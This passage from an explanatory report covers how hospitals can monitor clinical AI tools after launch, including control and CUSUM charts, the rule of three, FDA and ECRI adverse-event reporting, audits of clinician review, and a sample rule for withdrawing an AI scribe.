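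The clinicians spent 919 hours on the scoring criteria, including training, and testing each version cost about $3,600 in computing. Few hospitals could afford this, but a supplier can spread the cost over many customers. Canvas Medical's staff led the study, which did not measure patients' care or health. A hospital that uses such an agent should also have independent clinicians check a random sample of its live notes.

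### When a supplier changes the model

A new underlying model greatly improved Hyperscribe's scores, but the next one could do harm. Changes elsewhere in the system can also affect how an AI tool performs. The Royal College of Radiologists reported a case in which a breast screening site upgraded the software on its mammography system. The AI that read the images had not changed, but it began recommending recalls for nearly half of all studies, three times the previous rate. Staff had to set a new threshold to suit the new images.

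In another case, the supplier updated an AI tool that measures lung nodules, which are small spots on a CT scan. The hospital ran both versions on the same scans and found that they disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the measured sizes differed enough to change decisions about follow-up. A comparison like this shows that the update matters, but an expert still has to judge which version is right.

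A hospital can prepare for changes as follows:

1. **Agree on notice.** The contract should require written warning before the supplier changes the model, its instructions or its safeguards, and should let the hospital delay the change or return to the old version.
2. **Keep a fixed set of local cases.** It should include difficult and dangerous ones, with answers that clinicians have agreed. The supplier should not see it, or it could adjust the product to pass.
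3. **Run both versions on the set.** A language model needs several runs per case, because its answers vary.
4. **Compare case by case.** If the old version makes nine serious errors and the new one makes six, the update may have fixed eight and introduced five. Clinicians should look closely at the five.
5. **Introduce the change gradually.** A short silent run and a launch with a few users can reveal problems that the stored cases miss.

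The hospital may not be able to keep the old version for long, because the company that makes the underlying model can retire it. The contract should therefore let the hospital suspend the tool, and stop paying for it, until the new version has passed testing.

An AI tool may change without notice, and running a few fixed cases through it every day can reveal this. If a risk score should give the same result for the same input, any difference is a warning. With a language model, staff should look for a lasting shift, such as notes that suddenly become much shorter or stop listing allergies.

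### How often hospitals monitor their tools

Published examples of such monitoring are rare. Of the 39 sources that Andersen and colleagues found, only nine described a method tested or used in live care, excluding silent runs. Three sources covered differences between groups of patients, and only one of those described a method that had been put into practice. The only official guideline they found contained little guidance on which measures or statistical methods to use.

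The search by Andersen's team ended in November 2023, but newer reviews report similar findings. El Arab and colleagues examined 25 reviews published up to February 2026 and found that most recommended monitoring but few described mature programmes. This confirmation is only partly independent because the 25 included the review by Andersen's team. Another of the 25 reviews found that 84% of frameworks for introducing clinical AI covered planning, but only 24% covered improvement after launch. A later review of 18 individual studies by El Arab and colleagues found that direct evidence from live use came mostly from wealthy countries and was skewed towards radiology.

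These reviews show that hospitals have few tested monitoring programmes to copy. Because the reviews count publications, they cannot show how many hospitals monitor their tools without writing about it. Regulators offer little detailed guidance, according to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, and many health systems lack the necessary data systems and expertise.

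A small clinic could begin by counting technical faults daily, checking a few randomly chosen outputs each month, and naming one person to whom staff can report problems. It would need the supplier or a larger health network to monitor outcomes and subgroups, and should get a written commitment to do so before buying the tool.

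## Detecting decline and rare harm, and withdrawing a tool

An AI tool's error counts will rise and fall by chance, so a hospital that monitors them has to decide in advance how large a rise calls for action, what that action is and who may take it. Simple statistics can set this threshold for common errors. Serious harms are usually too rare for that, so hospitals have to investigate individual cases and share what they find.

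### Control charts

A control chart plots a measure over time against a fixed limit that chance alone would rarely push it past. Suppose 2% of an AI scribe's drafts contain a serious error, and reviewers check 100 random drafts a week. On average they will find two errors. If the alarm went off at three, it would be false about one week in three, so the hospital sets it at seven. For an error rate *p*, the chance of finding at least *a* errors in *n* drafts is:

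1 − Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed over *k* from 0 to *a* − 1

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* drafts from *n*. The table shows what happens if the error rate doubles to 4%, with two sizes of sample:

| | 100 drafts a week, alarm at 7 errors | 400 drafts a week, alarm at 17 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alarm each week, at 2% | 0.4% | Just under 0.4% |
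| Chance of an alarm each week, at 4% | 11% | 43% |
| Average time to detect the doubling | About 9 weeks | Just over 2 weeks |

Either chart gives a false alarm about once every five years. The smaller sample is much slower to detect the doubling, and in about one case in ten it takes more than 20 weeks. If the scribe produces 2,000 drafts a week, doctors receive an average of about 375 extra drafts with serious errors before the alarm with the smaller sample, and about 90 with the larger one. Reviewers read roughly the same number of drafts before the alarm (about 940 and 920), but the larger sample requires them to read four times as many in every week when nothing is wrong.

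The calculation assumes that the hospital knows the normal error rate. If it found six errors in 300 drafts before launch, its estimate is 2%, but the true rate could be from about 0.7% to 4.3%. The hospital should recalculate the limit after a few months of stable results. It should also investigate an unusually low count, because the reviewers may have become less careful.

The Royal College of Radiologists leaves each hospital to set its own sample sizes and alarm limits in proportion to the clinical risk. The college gives an example in which disagreement between AI and radiologists rises from 3% to 8%, which shows why sample size matters. With 100 cases in each audit, the rise is from three cases to eight, which could easily be chance (Z about 1.6). With 400 cases in each, it is from 12 to 32, which is very unlikely to be chance (Z about 3.1).

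### Cumulative-sum charts

A control chart treats each week separately, so a scribe with five errors every week would never reach a limit of seven. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, carries the excess forward. For the sample of 100 drafts, the hospital could update a running total each week like this:

new total = old total + errors this week − 3, or 0 if the result is negative

The 3 lies between the two errors expected normally and the four expected after a doubling. The total usually stays near zero while the scribe works normally and climbs when it gets worse. In this invented example, the alarm goes off when the total reaches 6:

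| Week | Errors in 100 drafts | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 5 | 6 (alarm) |

No single week came close to seven errors. On average, this chart detects a doubling in about six weeks instead of nine, and it gives a false alarm about once every nine years.

The control chart is slightly better at catching a sudden failure. If the error rate jumped to 10%, the chart would signal in the first week 88% of the time, compared with 68% for a running total that started at zero. A hospital can run both charts on the same sample, though this causes slightly more false alarms.

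### The rule of three

Neither chart helps detect a harm that occurs once in thousands of cases. A hospital may see none for a year and conclude that the tool is safe. But by the rule of three, which also applies to a sample of outputs without errors, seeing no harm in *n* cases is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3/*n*.

In the 2025 study in Kenya, clinicians had access to AI Consult in 20,589 visits. Even if the tool had harmed nobody in those visits, its true rate of harm could be about 1 in 6,900. OpenAI's estimate of the errors the tool could prevent at Penda implies roughly 400,000 visits a year there, so at that rate the tool would harm nearly 60 patients a year.

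The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed every harm. If staff notice only a share *d* of harms, the highest plausible rate rises to:

3 / (*n* × *d*)

About 60% of the Kenyan patients did not answer the follow-up call, so for a harm that only the call could reveal, *d* would be about 0.4 and the limit would rise to about 1 in 2,700.

To rule out a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, a hospital needs 30,000 cases without harm, and more if staff overlook some harms. This calculation works only for harms that someone can trace to the tool. Some patients with sepsis die with or without an alert, so a hospital needs a comparison group to learn whether the alert changes the number of deaths.

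A hospital should not wait for a statistical signal before it acts on a serious harm. A single case in which an AI scribe left an allergy out of the note and the patient then received the drug is enough reason to investigate.

### Many subgroups and late outcomes

A hospital that checks many groups of patients will get more false alarms. If it tests 20 groups and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one is:

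1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

Weekly charts have the same problem. If a hospital runs 20 separate control charts, each with a 0.4% chance of a false alarm each week, it can expect a false alarm about every three months, compared with once in five years for a single chart. Both figures assume that the groups are independent, but they overlap because the same patient belongs to an age group and a sex. The true chance of at least one false alarm is therefore usually somewhat lower.

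Stricter limits for every group would reduce false alarms, but they would also hide real failures in small groups. A better approach is to choose in advance a few groups that there is reason to watch, such as patients who speak another language, and to treat a signal in any other group as a reason to collect new data. If each of the 20 groups has to fail two separate tests at the 5% level, the chance that at least one fails both by luck is about 5%.

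Monitoring small groups of patients also requires larger samples. A group that makes up 5% of patients contributes about five drafts to a weekly sample of 100, so collecting 100 drafts from that group takes about 20 weeks. Reviewers can speed this up by taking extra drafts from the group, which they report separately.

Outcomes that appear late are harder to monitor. If the measure is death within 30 days, the most recent month always looks too safe, because some patients who will die within that period are still alive. The hospital should plot only patients with complete follow-up, which delays detection by about a month. A cancer that a tool missed may take years to appear, and the supplier may have replaced the model by then, so the hospital should store the software version with every result. The Royal College of Radiologists suggests watching quicker signs of change in the meantime,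 such as how often the tool flags a scan as abnormal.

### The FDA's adverse-event reports

A fault that harms one patient in 10,000 might appear once a year in a single hospital and look like bad luck. Across 100 such hospitals it would appear about 100 times a year, but people would recognise the pattern only if the hospitals pooled their reports.

In the United States, manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain deaths and serious injuries involving medical devices. Manufacturers must also report malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. For decades the FDA published these reports in a database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Two types of product, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose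 monitor, accounted for 594 of them.

All 943 reports omitted where the event happened, and 32% omitted the date. Two reports recorded a patient's death but contained no sign that the device had caused it. Another report listed an injury after a heart test missed a problem, and the company later traced the mistake to a human analyst.

A more basic difficulty is that many AI faults do not look like malfunctions. If a tool gives 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease and only 30 of them have it, the tool is badly calibrated. No single wrong prediction shows this, but the FDA's system collects reports one event at a time. It also has no category for drift. If doctors ignore an alert because they find it useless, probably nobody will report it.

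The number of reports is also a poor measure of risk. The FDA warns in *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* that reports alone cannot establish how often an event happens or what caused it. People under-report events, and the database does not show how often each device is used. According to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, 5.2% of AI devices cleared by July 2023 had any adverse event on record, while 5.8% had a recall, so at least some recalled devices had no recorded adverse event.

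The TruDi Navigation System, which guides surgeons during sinus operations, shows how hard the reports are to interpret. According to Aaj News' *AI-enhanced medical device faces scrutiny after injury reports* (2026), the FDA received eight reports about it in roughly the three years before the manufacturer added AI in 2021, and at least 100 in roughly the four years after, including reports of at least ten injured patients.

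That is about nine times as many reports a year, which is a good reason to investigate. But surgeons may have used the device more often, and publicity or lawsuits may have prompted more reports. Two patients who had strokes are suing, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. Integra LifeSciences, the current owner, says the reports show only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong (Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*).

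In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, a single platform for reports on all the products it regulates. According to Chen's *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)* (2026), device reports moved there by the end of May, and the public can now see new ones within about a day. According to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), the move changed some of the codes companies use in electronic reports, but Chen found no change in which events companies must report. Faults will therefore become public sooner, but the gaps that Babic and colleagues found will remain.

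Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers also report every three months on changes in a device's training data, the conditions of its use and its performance. These reports could reveal drift, but only if the manufacturer knows about the change.

Hospitals can still learn from individual reports. Two of the 943 concerned a patient-monitoring platform that had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. Hospitals can't tell from two reports how common the fault is, but those with a similar product have a reason to test their own alerts.

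British hospitals can report incidents to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme without going through the supplier. The Royal College of Radiologists advises them to include events that almost caused an injury or that could have affected a diagnosis. The College also keeps a registry that hospitals can use to find others with the same tool.

### ECRI's reporting network and FDA contract

The FDA's mandatory reporting covers medical devices, which leaves out many AI scribes. ECRI, an American patient safety nonprofit, accepts reports on both devices and scribes. It has run a free and confidential reporting network for medical technology since 1972, and in August 2026 it extended the network to AI errors, including those that staff catch before they reach a patient. ECRI's experts investigate each report and share their findings with the person who sent it. If they find a safety risk, they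 warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators.

ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality and safety. In the past year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey cannot show how often AI tools make mistakes, because it counts people instead of uses. But if a third of safety managers do not know whether they have seen an AI error, a voluntary network will miss many errors.

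ECRI is also developing a more systematic approach under an FDA contract, announced on December 3, 2026, to monitor how AI devices perform in real use (ECRI, 2026). In November, its president, Marcus Schabacker, described the work as developing a way to evaluate devices over time with help from American hospitals (Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026). Yesil's *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (2026) reports that ECRI will analyse 12 months of data and post the results on public dashboards. ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, so if it starts collecting data after that, full results are unlikely before 2028.

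Data from many hospitals could reveal faults that single reports miss, such as poor calibration or a slow decline. FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* describes tools that FDA scientists are separately developing to detect changes in a device's inputs and monitor its output. A hospital that adopts an AI tool now cannot rely on multi-hospital data or FDA's tools, so it needs its own alarms.

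### Why human review needs its own audit

Hospitals often rely on a clinician to catch a tool's mistakes. Schabacker questions how much protection this gives, because a rule that someone must look at an X-ray does not show how often that person catches a serious error. If the tool makes serious errors in a share *e* of cases and reviewers catch a share *c* of them, the share that gets through is:

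*e* × (1 − *c*)

Suppose an AI scribe makes serious errors in 2% of drafts and doctors catch 90% of them, so 0.2% of notes enter the record with a serious error. If the scribe's error rate doubles, this rises to 0.4%. If the scribe's error rate stays at 2% but the doctors get tired or come to trust it too much, and catch only half of the errors, it rises to 1%. The second change does more harm, but a chart of the scribe's error rate would not show it.

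A hospital can measure *c* by comparing drafts with the notes that doctors signed. This takes a large sample, because 400 drafts would contain only about eight serious errors. A quicker method is to give clinicians practice cases with known errors. The hospital should never plant errors in real patients' records. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends such simulations for training staff to override wrong results, and the same cases can be used as a test. Clinicians may be more careful in a test than on a busy day, so the hospital should still check some signed notes.

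### A sample withdrawal rule

A withdrawal rule is a condition, set in advance, under which a hospital restricts a tool or switches it off. Schabacker says health systems should decide, before they introduce a tool, who can restrict it or switch it off. Health Data Management distinguishes between overriding the tool immediately, suspending it across a unit, and bringing it back. Different people can make these decisions.

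A rule for the scribe in the earlier example might look like this:

| Trigger | Action | Who may take it |
|---|---|---|
| A clinician does not trust a draft | Discard it and write the note by hand | The clinician, without asking anyone |
| Seven errors in a week, or a running total of 6 | Check 400 more drafts within a week | The person in charge of the tool |
| A serious error in at least 13 of those 400 | Suspend the scribe throughout the hospital | The clinical lead or a named deputy |
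| A scribe error harms a patient or nearly does | Suspend the scribe in that unit the same day and investigate | The senior clinician on duty, at any hour |

The limit for the 400 extra drafts is 13 instead of 17 because the first alarm has already raised concern. The extra check will lead to a suspension about 81% of the time if the error rate has really doubled, and about 6% of the time if the first alarm was false. The weekly checks continue, so a real decline that the extra check misses can still trigger another alarm.

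While the scribe is withdrawn, doctors type or dictate their notes. If the hospital has booked more patients because of the scribe, it reduces the bookings, since rushed notes would also contain errors. Reviewers check the notes written while errors were rising, starting with allergies and medicines, and correct any mistakes. The hospital tells patients about any error that affected their care, and reports the fault to the supplier and to ECRI.

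**What must be shown before the scribe returns.** The patient safety committee decides, and neither the supplier nor the manager whose budget depends on the scribe has a vote. The committee needs three things:

- an explanation of the fault, and evidence that the supplier has fixed it
- a pass on the hospital's fixed set of local cases
- no more than nine serious errors in 400 new drafts from a silent run

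A scribe whose error rate has returned to 2% would meet the last condition about 72% of the time, while one still at 4% would meet it only about 4% of the time. With a larger sample, fewer repaired scribes would fail. Once the scribe passes, it returns to a few clinics first, with a larger weekly sample than before.

Switching off a sepsis alert can harm patients, so the hospital has to restore its previous warning score at the same time and tell every ward that the alert is off. It can keep the alert running silently to learn what went wrong. A fall in the alert's predictive value should trigger a review but not an automatic shutdown, because early treatment may have prevented the events it predicted. If the fault affects only one group, such as children, the hospital can withdraw the tool for that group and keep it for the rest.

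The hospital should rehearse its rule for suspending the tool. In a drill at night or on a weekend, the senior clinician on duty tries to suspend it, and the wards switch to the backup. If that clinician cannot find the control or has to wait for the supplier to answer the phone, the hospital should fix the problem before the tool goes live.
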